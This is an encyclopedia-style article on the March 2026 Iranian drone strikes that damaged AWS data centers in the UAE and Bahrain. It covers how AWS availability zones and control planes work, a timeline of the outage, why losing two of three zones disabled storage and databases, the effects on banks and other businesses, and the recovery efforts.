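# Iranian strikes on Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, 2026

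## Cloud and AI data centers in the Gulf before March 2026

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel opened an offensive against Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged by a nearby strike. The strikes disabled more equipment at once than AWS's usual backup design allows for, so banks, payment firms and the ride-hailing company Careem lost service. In September, Amazon told customers that some of their data was permanently lost.

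AWS rents computing power to customers such as banks and ministries, which use servers in its data centers over the internet instead of buying and housing their own. Companies that do this from very large data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscale providers. AWS customers choose a region, which is a group of data centers in one geographic area, rather than a specific building. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, counted 39 AWS regions worldwide, including three in the Middle East, located in the UAE, Bahrain and Israel. AWS calls the UAE region ME-CENTRAL-1 and the Bahrain region ME-SOUTH-1.

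### Regions and zones

Every AWS region contains at least three Availability Zones (zones). A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network, so that one zone can fail without the others. According to AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones*, the zones in a region are "many kilometers" apart but within 100 km (60 miles) of each other. The three zones in the UAE are labeled mec1-az1, mec1-az2 and mec1-az3.

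Synchronous replication limits how far apart zones can be. The database confirms a payment only once another zone has a copy of the record, so a failure a moment later loses nothing. The user has to wait for the signal to travel there and back, which takes about a millisecond over 100 km of optical fiber, a delay too short to notice. Keeping the second copy in Europe would add tens of milliseconds to every write.

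AWS keeps zones apart so that no single hazard should affect two at once. *AWS Fault Isolation Boundaries*, a whitepaper from November 2022, lists the hazards as failures of utility power, water or fiber, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods. Zones share no generators or cooling equipment, and AWS staggers its software updates so that a bad one does not reach every zone on the same day.

This arrangement protects a customer against the loss of one zone, but only if the customer has paid for spare capacity. The same whitepaper gives the example of a service that needs six servers to carry its load. With two servers in each of three zones, the failure of one zone leaves four, which is too few. If the customer instead rents nine servers, three per zone, six remain after any one zone fails. That is 50% more servers than the load requires, and it still doesn't cover a second failure, which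 would leave only three. To survive the loss of two zones within one region, the customer would need six servers in every zone, or eighteen in all.

Some AWS services leave it to customers to spread their systems across zones. Customers choose the zone for each EC2 server they rent and each EBS disk they attach to it. For S3, which stores files, and DynamoDB, a database, AWS spreads the data across several zones itself, and customers choose only the region. AWS designed S3 to recover automatically from the failure of a single zone.

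### Control planes and failover

Failover means switching a service from failed equipment to working equipment elsewhere. How well it works depends a good deal on the division of AWS's software into a control plane and a data plane. Customers use the control plane to create, move and reconfigure what they rent. When someone orders a new server, the control plane finds a physical machine with room, prepares a disk, sets up the network connection and applies the security rules. The data plane delivers the service itself, such as running an existing server or reading a stored file.

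Control planes are more complex than data planes and so fail more often. AWS therefore built the data plane to keep working without the control plane. A server that is already running stays up when the control plane fails, and can even come back up after a reboot. AWS calls this static stability. Its paper *Static stability* advises customers to set up spare capacity before anything fails. A customer with idle servers in a second zone then only has to send its traffic there. One that planned to launch replacements after the failure needs a working control plane during the outage, and free machines in the surviving zones, which other customers from the failed zone will also want.

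Some control planes are outside the regions they serve. The control plane for Route 53, the AWS service that translates web addresses and so directs users to one site or another, is in us-east-1, in northern Virginia, so damage in the Gulf would not affect it. A Gulf customer could still redirect its users to another continent if it had systems running there to receive them.

### One region or several

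A multi-zone service runs, or keeps copies of its data, in several zones of one region, while a multi-region service does so in several regions. AWS isolates its regions from one another so that problems in one do not spread. Data that a customer stores in the Bahrain region exists only there unless the customer arranges a copy elsewhere.

Those copies usually lag behind. Waiting for confirmation from a region thousands of kilometers away would slow everything down, so most multi-region systems copy a little late, and whatever has not yet crossed when the first region fails is lost. Planners put numbers on what they can bear. The recovery point objective is the amount of recent data, measured in time, that a business can afford to lose. The recovery time objective is how long it can stay down. In a February 2021 whitepaper, *Disaster Recovery of Workloads on AWS*, AWS described four arrangements,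 which run from cheap and slow to expensive and fast:

- backup and restore, where only copies of the data wait in the second location;
- pilot light, where the data stays current there but most servers are off;
- warm standby, a small working version of the whole service;
- multi-site active/active, where both locations serve users all the time.

Even the last of these can fail. All parts of an application have to move together, staff have to rehearse the move, and the second site may not work if the company hasn't kept the two sites consistent.

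AWS advised in its 2022 whitepaper that most customers can meet their goals in a single region. *AWS multi-Region fundamentals* (Formento, 2025) repeated this advice in September 2025, six months before the strikes, and warned that a badly built multi-region system can be less available than a simple one. The advice is sensible for everyday faults, but it means that a company that ran everything in the UAE, spread over three zones, was following AWS's guidance.

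Customers with a legal or contractual duty to keep certain data inside a country (data residency) had less choice of backup sites. AWS's *Disaster recovery is different in the cloud* suggested that in a country with only one AWS region, these customers could use the region's zones as separate recovery sites. The UAE and Bahrain had one region each, so a bank there that followed this suggestion had its backup site within 100 km of its main one.

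### AWS in Bahrain and the UAE

The Middle East had only one cloud data center in 2018, run by the Chinese company Alibaba in Dubai, according to Christian (2026) in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. By March 2026, providers had opened 18 new cloud regions, and Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Huawei and Tencent had joined Alibaba and AWS.

AWS announced its Bahrain region in September 2017, and Bahraini officials welcomed it as a way to diversify the economy. According to AWS (2019), the region opened on 30 July 2019 with three availability zones. The customers AWS named at the launch included the Bahraini stock exchange, the banks Emirates NBD and Bank ABC, the airline Flydubai, and Careem, which had used AWS since 2012 and had 33 million customers by the time of the launch.

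Bahrain's government committed to AWS more deeply than an ordinary customer would. Mohammed Ali AlQaed, head of the country's Information & eGovernment Authority, expected the government's Cloud First policy to put 30% of the 72 government entities on AWS by December 2019 and shut most government data centers by June 2020. The National Bureau of Revenue had already launched its value-added tax system on AWS in just under two months and, by its own account, at 40% lower cost. Closing government data centers saves money but also removes a possible backup.

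The UAE region followed in August 2022, again with three zones. AWS planned to spend $5 billion on it through 2036, and named Dubai Islamic Bank, the Ministry of Health and Prevention and the school operator GEMS Education among its customers. (Both launch announcements list AWS customers across the Middle East and beyond, so a name on the list does not prove that the company kept its data in that particular region.)

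The Gulf attracted AWS because local servers could respond faster to users there and meet customers' data residency requirements. A server in Abu Dhabi, for example, answers a user in Dubai faster than one in Ireland. Amazon first announced the UAE region in *Continuing our investment in the Middle East* (All Things Distributed, 2021), presenting it as a place where local customers with residency requirements could store their data. At the launch, GEMS and the education company Alef both gave this as a reason to welcome the region.

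AWS did not include energy or Gulf capital among its reasons for either opening, and the $5 billion was Amazon's own money. Those two factors, prominent in discussions of the region as a computing hub, matter more for AI data centers, which need far more electricity. One example is Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi whose backers include OpenAI and the Emirati company G42.

### Physical attack in pre-war planning

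AWS's published guidance partly shows which disasters cloud planners had in mind. The 2021 whitepaper sorted them into natural disasters, technical failures and human actions. Its examples of human actions were a mistaken configuration and an outsider gaining access to a system, and it did not list armed attack. AWS called the loss of an entire region "unlikely" and accepted that a customer might reasonably have no recovery plan for a disaster that was improbable enough. AWS's *REL13-BP02 Use defined recovery strategies to meet the recovery objectives* (2022) presented the use of several zones as protection against fires, floods and major power outages, and described events that required more than this as "unlikely". Chan noted that physical security at AWS sites, which includes guards, fences, cameras and alarms, is there to stop intruders and would do nothing against a missile.

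One company wrote these manuals for its customers, and they do not show what Amazon's site planners, its insurers or the Gulf defense ministries thought about the danger. The danger was public knowledge, since Yemen's Houthi movement had attacked Abu Dhabi with drones and missiles in January 2022, seven months before the UAE region opened, and killed three people.

Distance between zones also protects less against war than against floods. A flood covers a limited area, so a few tens of kilometers can keep the second site safe, but an attacker whose drones can reach one zone can probably reach the next, and can choose to hit both on the same day. AWS's disaster-recovery guidance already advised customers who risked losing several distant data centers together to consider using several regions. To protect itself this way, a customer in the UAE would have had to identify war as a risk and choose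 a region other than the nearest one, in Bahrain, which was also within Iran's reach.

### The outbreak of war

On 19 February 2026, Iran warned the United Nations that if it were attacked, it would treat the "hostile force's" bases, facilities and assets in the region as legitimate targets (Ward and Singh, 2026, *Iran tells UN chief it will respond decisively*). The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, between rounds of nuclear talks that Oman was mediating, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles the same day at American bases in Qatar, Kuwait, the UAE and Bahrain, and other missiles landed in Abu Dhabi, Doha, Kuwait City and Riyadh (University of Oxford, 2026). Qatar had detected 83 ballistic missiles and 12 drones by the end of the day (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), and debris from an intercepted missile killed a civilian in the UAE.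 Iran claimed self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter. In a letter of 28 February, its Permanent Mission in Geneva wrote that by starting the war, the United States had made "all its bases, facilities, and assets" legitimate targets. The letter did not name any company or data center. Iran's delegate told the Security Council that his country would strike only American bases and assets and was not challenging its neighbors' sovereignty (Iran Watch, 2026, *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East*). Bahrain, speaking for the Gulf states, rejected any justification for the strikes. The Gulf states that hosted American bases insisted they had not let the United States attack Iran from them, and *UK arguments for US operations from its bases* (Chatham House, 2026) judged that Iran had itself committed aggression against them. Drones hit the AWS data centers on 1 March.

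## The strikes of 1 March 2026 and what they damaged

Drones first hit an AWS data center in the UAE at about 4:30 p.m. local time on Sunday, 1 March, and started a fire. A second UAE availability zone and one in Bahrain failed about sixteen hours later. AWS did not publicly mention drones until the early hours of 3 March.

The chronology relies mainly on AWS's Health Dashboard, the company's public page for fault notices. The outage-tracking services IsDown and Pingoru kept copies of the notices, in *Increased Error Rates* (2026) for the UAE and *Multiple services — me-south-1* (2026) for Bahrain. The time on a notice is when AWS told customers about a problem, which may be an hour or more after the problem began. Companies that run on AWS sometimes noticed sooner, and the earliest start time for the second wave of failures comes from the status page of Confluent, a data-streaming company,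 in *Elevated error rates in AWS me-south-1 and me-central-1 regions* (2026). All times in the table are UAE time, one hour ahead of Bahrain.

| UAE time | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, about 4:30 p.m. | mec1-az2 | First impact and fire |
| 4:51 p.m. | UAE region | AWS posts its first notice, of unspecified "issues" |
| 5:19 p.m. | mec1-az2 | AWS reports a "localized power issue" |
| 9:41 p.m. | mec1-az2 | AWS reports that "objects" struck the data center |
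| 2 March, about 9:00 a.m. | mec1-az3 and mes1-az2 (Bahrain) | Confluent's services begin to fail |
| 9:56 a.m. | mes1-az2 | AWS reports errors in Bahrain |
| 9:59 a.m. | UAE region | AWS reports new connectivity problems |
| 10:46 a.m. | mec1-az3 | AWS confirms a "localized power issue" in a second UAE zone |
| 11:09 a.m. | mes1-az2 | AWS reports a "localized power issue" in Bahrain |
| 6:22 p.m. | UAE region | AWS expects repairs to take at least a day |
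| 3 March, 4:19 a.m. | Both regions | AWS attributes the damage to drone strikes |
| 8:14 p.m. | UAE region | AWS moves further updates to customers' private dashboards |

### The times of the three strikes

AWS gave a time only for the first strike, "around 4:30 AM PST", which was 4:30 in the afternoon in the UAE, twelve hours ahead. Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted* (2026) and MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* (2026) both convert the time correctly. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defense institute RUSI, places the UAE strikes "before sunrise" on 1 March, probably because someone dropped the time zone.

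AWS also gave slightly inconsistent times for the outage. Its 2 March notice said mec1-az2 had lost power at about 4:00 a.m. Pacific, half an hour before the impact that supposedly caused the loss. The later time is more likely, because Snowflake's *AWS* (2026), the status page of a data company that runs on AWS, lists the outage as starting at 4:25 p.m. UAE time (4:25 a.m. Pacific).

Nobody has published a time for the strike on mec1-az3, but it most likely happened on the morning of 2 March, shortly before 9:00. Its effects reached Confluent at about 9:00, almost two hours before AWS named the zone. The drone may have hit earlier, since a damaged building can run for a while on batteries and generators. But AWS had told customers at 9:41 p.m. on 1 March that the other zones were "functioning normally", and a zone with a direct hit is unlikely to have kept running all night.

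The same reasoning applies to Bahrain, where Confluent's trouble also began at about 9:00 a.m. UAE time (8:00 a.m. locally) on Monday, 2 March. The RUSI analysts dated the damage there to the morning of 1 March, a day before the zone failed. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* dates all three strikes to Sunday, 1 March. That could be correct in US time, because 9:00 a.m. on Monday in the UAE was 9:00 p.m. on Sunday in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters. In Gulf time, only the first strike certainly fell on 1 March.

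### From "objects" to drone strikes

On Sunday evening, AWS wrote that "objects" had struck its data center, "creating sparks and fire". Iran had been firing on the UAE since the day before. When Reuters asked whether the two were connected, AWS would neither confirm nor deny it (Dey and Rajan, 2026, *Amazon's cloud unit reports fire after objects hit UAE data center*). The trade magazine CRN also asked but had received no reply when it published *'Objects' Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East*.

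AWS gave vaguer descriptions on Monday. It called the failure of mec1-az3 a "localized power issue", without mentioning objects or fire, and used the same phrase for Bahrain. At 12:52 p.m. it still described one localized power issue affecting two zones, even though zones have separate power. AWS first indicated wider physical damage on the dashboard at 6:22 p.m., when it said recovery would require "repair of facilities, cooling and power systems".

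Three hours earlier, at 3:27 p.m., an AWS customer had described the damage more plainly. Kong, a software company, told its users in *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) that "significant physical infrastructure damage" in both countries would slow the recovery. Kong was in contact with its cloud provider, so AWS may have told some customers privately what it had not yet posted.

AWS acknowledged the strikes at 4:19 a.m. UAE time on 3 March (the afternoon of 2 March in Seattle). It said both regions had suffered physical damage "as a result of drone strikes". Drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE, and another strike had landed "in close proximity" to one in Bahrain. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) confirms that AWS had not said this before. The notice referred to "the ongoing conflict in the Middle East"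 and did not name Iran. It came nearly 36 hours after the first notice of disruption, according to the technology news site The Stack, which added that Amazon declined to answer questions outside the status page.

Amazon gave no reason for the delay. The phrase "localized power issue" described what customers experienced, and in the first hours AWS's engineers may not have known much more, since they could not enter a burning building. But by 9:41 p.m. on Sunday, the company knew that something had struck one site, and customers were deciding where to move their systems. At 6:01 a.m. on Monday, AWS was still recommending other zones in the UAE as well as other regions. Three hours later, the second zone failed. If AWS had reported a drone strike on Sunday night, customers would have had a better reason to leave the region altogether, although anyone in the Gulf that night knew that drones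 and missiles were falling.

The detailed public record stops on the evening of 3 March, when AWS wrote that it better understood the immediate phase of the event and would send further updates only to affected customers. Its estimate of "at least a day" was far too short. Services at the damaged sites were still offline or severely disrupted on 6 March, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Data Centers Become Wartime Targets After Drone Strikes* (2026).

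### How the damage arose

AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and, at some sites, water damage from firefighting. At mec1-az2, where the sequence is clearest, the impact started a fire, and the fire department then shut off the outside power supply and the building's generators.

Generators normally power a data center when the grid fails, but firefighters had to switch them off too, because water and live electrical equipment together can kill. Servers that the drone had not touched therefore also lost power. AWS needed official permission to turn the electricity back on and was still waiting for it more than five hours after the impact.

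Water caused further damage. Tom's Hardware attributed it to automatic fire suppression systems, but AWS wrote of fire suppression "activities", which could equally mean hoses. Technicians have to dry and test wet equipment before they can safely restore power to it. They also need working cooling first, since servers in a closed hall otherwise overheat within minutes.

Business Insider reviewed an internal Amazon document, and JBizNews reposted its article as *Amazon says 3 data centers were damaged by drone strikes*. According to the document, a data center that Amazon calls DXB62 took a "direct impact" and suffered "major structural damage". Water inside was 3 to 4 centimeters deep before it fell to less than 1 centimeter. Fourteen cabinets, or racks, of EC2 servers went offline, along with five other racks. The power cuts stopped the air-handling units that control the temperature, and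 some units also broke down mechanically. Amazon evacuated staff and watched conditions through thirty cameras.

The document also covered two neighboring sites. DXB61 shut down on Sunday after an "indirect impact" and a small fire, and nobody could enter it without government approval. DXB60 lost only its WiFi.

These figures are plausible, but they come from one document, which one outlet saw and did not publish. PYMNTS and others that repeated parts of the account relied on that outlet's article. Amazon's public statement supports the general description of structural damage, power loss and water damage, but does not confirm the figures.

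Nineteen racks is a small number for a hyperscale data center, which typically holds hundreds or thousands. If the count is right, the loss of power and cooling probably did far more to take the zone down than the destruction of servers did. But the count dates from the first days, before anyone could have inspected everything, so it can't be final.

### Conflicting reports

Amazon counts three damaged sites, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. ThaiCERT's *Drone Attacks on AWS Data Centers in the Middle East* (2026), a bulletin from Thailand's computer emergency team, lists three in the UAE and a fourth in Bahrain, but later mentions only two direct hits in the UAE. The extra site looks like a misreading of Amazon's total.

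The leaked document describes one direct and one indirect impact in the UAE, whereas AWS announced two direct strikes there. The document may predate a closer inspection, or the second direct strike may have hit a building that Business Insider did not mention. Amazon has not published which buildings belong to which zone, so the discrepancy remains unresolved.

Satellite images provide independent evidence of one hit. *Ground Truth* (2026), by the satellite-data company SynMax, compared images of selected data centers in the UAE and Bahrain from 1 and 2 March. It found a change at only one, on the roof of an AWS building in the Khalifa Industrial Zone. The images had a resolution of three meters, too coarse to show a small hole, and SynMax warned that some damage might not be visible. The lack of visible damage to a second roof is therefore only weak evidence against Amazon's statement.

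The same images help locate the strikes. The Khalifa Industrial Zone is in the emirate of Abu Dhabi, between the cities of Abu Dhabi and Dubai, though 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* placed the fires in Dubai. Business Insider also guessed Dubai, because DXB is the code of the city's airport. MEED, a Middle East business publication, reported that AWS had one data center in Dubai and two in Abu Dhabi. If so, at least one of the two the drones hit was in Abu Dhabi, and DXB is Amazon's name for the whole cluster. It is unknown whether the other was in Dubai.

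404 Media's headline also blamed missiles, though its updated article attributed the damage to drones, as Amazon did. The confusion is understandable because the Emirati military had by then counted two cruise missiles, 165 ballistic missiles and more than 540 drones fired at the country. The RUSI analysts identified the weapons as Shaheds, propeller-driven Iranian drones that explode on impact. That is likely, given how many Iran has, but Amazon did not name a model, and the analysts cited no wreckage or footage.

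Accounts of the Bahrain strike differ in a similar way. Fortune (2026) described a drone that landed near the data center, while the RUSI analysts wrote that debris from a nearby strike caused the damage. Amazon's phrase, a drone strike "in close proximity", fits both accounts and does not specify whether the drone was aimed at the data center and missed or had another target.

None of these accounts includes a death or injury at the three sites, but Amazon has not ruled one out. On 3 March, the defense news site DefenseScoop asked whether the strikes had harmed or killed anyone. An AWS spokesperson did not answer directly and pointed to the public updates, where the company wrote only that it was "prioritizing the safety of our personnel".

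### Whether this was the first such attack

The claim that the strikes were the first of their kind circulated widely, in several versions. Tom's Hardware reported that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, called them the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. The RUSI analysts wrote without qualification that nobody had used physical force against public cloud infrastructure before. The Stack wrote more cautiously that this "appears to be" the first such attack on a hyperscale data center. PYMNTS, summarizing Business Insider, said these were apparently the first known military strikes aimed directly at a big technology company's data centers.

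Physical attacks on data centers predate 2026, although Egypt Independent described them as "unique to 2026". According to Microsoft, Russia fired a cruise missile at a Ukrainian government data center early in its 2022 invasion. That data center belonged to a state at war and served its government, whereas AWS's sites in the Gulf belonged to an American company and served banks, shops and ministries in countries that had not joined the offensive.

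The Uptime Institute's narrower claim is better supported. No earlier confirmed military strike on a data center run by Amazon, Microsoft or Google is known, and in this case the owner confirmed the hits. Versions of the claim that describe the data centers as deliberate targets also need evidence of Iran's intent. Amazon's statement contains none, and the IRGC's later claim concerned the Bahrain site, which Amazon said had not taken a direct hit.

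## How losing two of three zones disrupted a whole cloud region

For about sixteen hours after the first strike, the UAE region had two working zones out of three, and most AWS services there recovered or kept running. After mec1-az3 failed on the morning of 2 March, customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region. File storage and databases failed even for companies whose servers were in the undamaged zone. The second loss did much more harm than the first because some AWS services need two working zones, and many others depend on those services.

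### Servers and disks in one zone

When the fire department cut the power at mec1-az2, the EC2 servers and EBS disks in that zone stopped. To keep running, a customer needed a second server elsewhere or had to rebuild the lost one from a snapshot, a copy of a disk's contents at one moment. At 7:09 p.m. on 1 March, AWS advised affected customers to restore from snapshots and launch replacements in one of the other two zones or in another region.

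By 8:59 p.m., so many customers were looking for space in the two remaining zones that AWS warned of longer waits and suggested trying other types of server. Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame said in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) that losing one data center matters little because others in the same zone take over its work, but that after several losses there may not be enough capacity left. The same applies to zones within a region. Cloudways, a web-hosting company, blamed the "massive load on the remaining zone" for its customers' problems on 2 March, in a notice copied in Pingoru's *AWS Middle East (UAE) Outage* (2026).

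The loss of the second zone also affected backups. AWS keeps disk snapshots in S3, so customers whose only snapshots were in the UAE had trouble reaching them.

### Storage and databases spread over three zones

S3 does not keep a file in any one zone. It cuts the file into pieces, adds spare pieces calculated from the others, and spreads them all over three zones. Suppose any six pieces out of nine are enough to rebuild a file, and each zone holds three. The loss of one zone leaves six, which is just enough. The loss of two leaves three, and nobody can read the file until another zone comes back, although a third of the pieces are undamaged. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

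AWS (2026) wrote in its health log on the afternoon of 2 March that S3 "continued to operate normally" after mec1-az2 lost power. Once mec1-az3 also failed, customers had high failure rates when storing and retrieving data.

DynamoDB has the same limit for a different reason. It divides each table into partitions, keeps a copy of each partition in three zones, and accepts a change only when two of the three copies have recorded it. Without this rule, a network fault that separated the zones could let each copy accept changes on its own, and someone with 100 dirhams in an account could spend them three times. The rule also means that a single surviving copy has to stop accepting changes, because from inside its zone, two copies without power look the same as two that are still running but cut off by a broken cable.

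Other databases with majority rules had the same problem. MongoDB, which runs its database for customers on AWS, warned in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that databases hosted only in the UAE might be completely unavailable, while those with copies in several regions might have little or no disruption. It suggested adding voting members in another region. A database with only one of its three members working has no majority, but if the customer adds two members in Europe, three of five are working and the database can resume.

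Bahrain, by contrast, lost only one of its three zones that same morning. AWS moved most services away from the failed zone, and servers already running in the other two were unaffected. According to Pingoru's copy of the log, AWS had restored the functions for managing servers and networks in those two zones by 6:23 p.m. UAE time, about eight and a half hours after the first notice.

The software company Kong went through both stages in the UAE. Its service there began returning errors at about 5 p.m. on 1 March, and by 10:41 p.m. Kong reported that most of it had recovered. The loss of more capacity then caused what the company called a major outage.

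### Control-plane failures in the working zones

Losing even one zone broke some functions in the two healthy ones. When a server fails, a customer will often want to move its public network address (which AWS calls an Elastic IP address) to a working server, so that users can still reach the service at the same address. This takes two control-plane operations, detaching the address from the failed server and attaching it to the working one. Shortly after midnight on 2 March, AWS reported errors when customers requested or attached addresses. At 2:28 a.m. it added that they could not detach addresses from equipment in the failed zone. A company with a healthy server in mec1-az1 could therefore be unable to redirect users to it by moving the address.

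Some read-only requests failed too. Customers that asked for a list of all their network connections got an error, and AWS advised them to look up each connection by its ID instead. AWS expected the full lists to keep failing until mec1-az2 recovered, presumably because a full list needs a response from every zone.

AWS repaired the address functions in stages and announced at 6:01 a.m., more than thirteen hours after the strike, that customers could again move addresses out of the disabled zone. Customers had about three hours to use the repair before mec1-az3 failed.

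When the second zone failed, customers could no longer launch new servers anywhere in the region. Servers already running in mec1-az1 mostly stayed up, as AWS intended when it separated the control plane from the data plane. The AWS Management Console website and the command-line tools, which customers use to manage the services they rent, also malfunctioned.

A later AWS update helps explain why intact machines in mec1-az1 were of so little use. The data-privacy company Securiti reproduced the update on 6 March on its status page, *Major Service Disruption* (2026). AWS wrote that recovering certain DynamoDB partitions would allow its "foundational services to provision EC2 capacity". AWS's software for allocating servers therefore depended on a database that had lost its majority. Other services also depended on DynamoDB and S3, including Lambda, which runs short programs on demand.

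Some companies were slow to update their advice to customers. Red Hat, which runs a platform for business applications on AWS, was still telling customers at 5:37 p.m. on 2 March to move their work to another zone, according to its *AWS Outage* page (2026). AWS had said almost seven hours earlier that nobody could launch new servers in the region. At 9:52 p.m., Red Hat began advising customers to move to other regions, ideally in Europe.

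### Why independent failures are the wrong model

A simple calculation illustrates why three zones look very safe on paper. Assume that each zone has a 0.001 chance of failing in a given period, and that the failures are independent. The probabilities here are invented and are not AWS's figures. The chance that at least two of the three fail is:

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

That is about 3 in a million. Now add a common cause, such as a war, with a 0.0001 chance of disabling two or more zones in the same period. This is only a tenth as likely as the failure of any particular zone, but it amounts to 100 in a million, some 33 times the risk from independent failures. Better generators or cooling would then make almost no difference to the total:

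| Illustrative assumption | Independent failures, per million | Common cause, per million | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 100 | 103 |
| Each zone ten times more reliable | 0.03 | 100 | 100 |
| Common cause half as likely | 3 | 50 | 53 |

Assuming that zones fail independently is even more misleading after one has failed. With these numbers, that assumption gives about a 1 in 500 chance that at least one of the two remaining zones also fails in the same period. On the night of 1 March the real chance was surely much higher, because Iran was still launching drones. The other zones were working normally that evening, but that was weak evidence that they would be working the next day.

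Even in peacetime, zones with separate power and cooling can fail together if they share software. In October 2025, a fault in the system that directs traffic to DynamoDB made the database unreachable throughout AWS's northern Virginia region, although every building was intact. AWS later explained that it produced a single traffic plan for the whole region because this made capacity easier to manage.

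### Services and businesses affected

The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reported that roughly 60 AWS services were disrupted. CIO Insider's *AWS and Microsoft Azure to Transfer Workloads to India and Singapore* (2026) gave a matching count, with 25 services listed as "disrupted" and 34 as "degraded". The number later grew to about 140 in AWS's log for the UAE, where all but five were still marked as disrupted in mid-September. These figures count AWS products, from basic storage to specialist tools, not the businesses or people who lost service.

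Three large banks had problems at the same time. Emirates NBD warned of delays in its phone and WhatsApp banking, First Abu Dhabi Bank's app showed a notice of "intermittent service disruption", and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's (ADCB) app was unavailable, according to The National's *Phone banking and digital apps of some UAE banks disrupted* (2026). ADCB blamed a "region-wide IT disruption", but the newspaper said any link to the AWS fire was unclear. Christian later listed all three banks among the businesses affected by the damage. The timing makes this likely, but the banks' statements at the time did not name AWS.

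ADCB had the longest reported disruption of the three. Its app and contact center were still down on about 4 March, when EnterpriseAM checked the bank's website for *AWS signals its Mideast services aren't coming back online soon*. By then the food-delivery company Talabat, the trading app Sarwa and the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan were working again.

Alaan, which provides company cards and expense software, lost only part of its service. Customers could not open its app or website or submit receipts, even by WhatsApp or email, but Alaan told them that card payments and deposits were working as usual. Payments probably ran on systems outside the failed region.

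Snowflake, the data company, gave a more exact record of its outage. From 4:25 p.m. on 1 March, customers in the UAE region might be unable to sign in, run queries or manage their data. At 6:07 p.m., well before the second zone failed, Snowflake told customers with copies in other regions to switch to them, while AWS was still recommending the UAE's other zones. Snowflake saw early signs of recovery overnight, but AWS then confirmed further disruption to service. At 10:17 p.m. on 2 March, about thirty hours after the outage began, Snowflake still expected the repair to take a day or more.

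### Recovery in March

AWS worked on the software and the buildings at the same time. Its engineers could not quickly replace cooling equipment or dry out server halls, but they could change S3 to work with the remaining equipment, repair DynamoDB tables and route traffic around the failed zones. They began with S3 and DynamoDB because many other services depended on them.

AWS restored the console first, partly early on 3 March, and called it operational by 1:04 p.m., although some pages still failed. S3 then partly recovered. By 4:58 p.m. customers could store new files and read them back, but many older files remained unavailable. AWS could change where S3 put pieces of new files, but software could not recreate missing pieces that were on servers without power. According to IsDown's copy of AWS's notices, full recovery of the older files depended on the damaged sites.

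DynamoDB took longer to recover, and on the afternoon of 3 March AWS had not yet seen meaningful improvement. According to the update that Securiti posted on 6 March, engineers had recovered some partitions, and Lambda and SQS, a service that passes messages between programs, were improving. AWS still limited how many new servers customers could launch, because customers rebuilding all at once could have used up the capacity it needed to restart its own services.

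By 4 March, AWS had also suspended automatic deletion of snapshots and backups where it could. Many customers save money by having AWS delete these copies after a set number of days, relying on newer ones to replace them. During the outage, there might have been no newer ones, so the schedule could have erased the last good copy.

Customers had difficulty moving their systems out of the region because the tools for doing so were also impaired. AWS urged them to leave but acknowledged that AWS Backup, which many would have used to copy servers, disks and databases elsewhere, was not working properly. It prioritized repairing these tools. It expected physical repairs to restore mec1-az3 before mec1-az2, but on 17 March Securiti reported that AWS was still working on the second zone and limiting the use of S3. Two zones remained impaired on 1 April, according to MongoDB.

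### Careem's move and customers that had to wait

Careem, the Dubai ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its operations to other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). The article presents the move as an example of multi-region resilience but does not describe what Careem had prepared. Careem said its services were fully operational by Tuesday, 3 March, according to the same site's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*.

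Careem needed usable data outside the country, and after the morning of 2 March it could no longer count on S3 in the UAE region to supply it. It must therefore have had copies abroad already, made them while two zones were still working, or retrieved what it needed from systems in mec1-az1. It also needed servers in the new region, which it could launch because control planes outside the Gulf were healthy, but staff needed the programs and settings to install on them. They then had to redirect users, which they could do through Route 53. These steps had to cover the whole service because a ride needs the map, the driver's app and the payment system at the same time.

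Careem's experience may have given it an advantage. It was an AWS customer years before AWS opened its first Gulf region, so it must once have run its AWS systems from outside the Gulf.

EnterpriseAM, a business news publisher, made the same move more slowly. It told readers in *Dubai's data center outage exposes vulnerable region ecosystem* that its website, which ran on AWS in the UAE, was down for more than a day. Staff moved the site to another AWS region and restored missing material by hand from the company's own computers. This is feasible for a few days of news articles, but a bank would find it much harder to restore even a few minutes of missing payments this way.

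The outage disrupted a service in the UAE region run by AutoRABIT, which makes tools for releasing business software. The company told customers in *AWS ME-CENTRAL-1 Region Outage (UAE)* (2026) that it was "dependent on AWS regional recovery". Its status page records an outage from 10:46 a.m. on 2 March to 7:00 a.m. on 14 March, almost twelve days. The closing entry repeats the original text word for word, so the service may have returned somewhat before the page was updated.

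Securiti's UAE services were also down on 2 March. By 6 March the company had reconnected to a database of people's privacy choices, and it then offered to help customers copy that data out of the country. In September, AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in mec1-az2.

### Whether the multi-zone design failed

AWS's notices support the view that the strikes exceeded what the system was designed to withstand. S3 was supposed to survive the loss of one zone and did, but AWS had never promised that it would survive the loss of two. AWS had also advised customers to consider using several regions if they needed protection against wider disasters, and as Christian noted, customers were responsible for their own remote backups.

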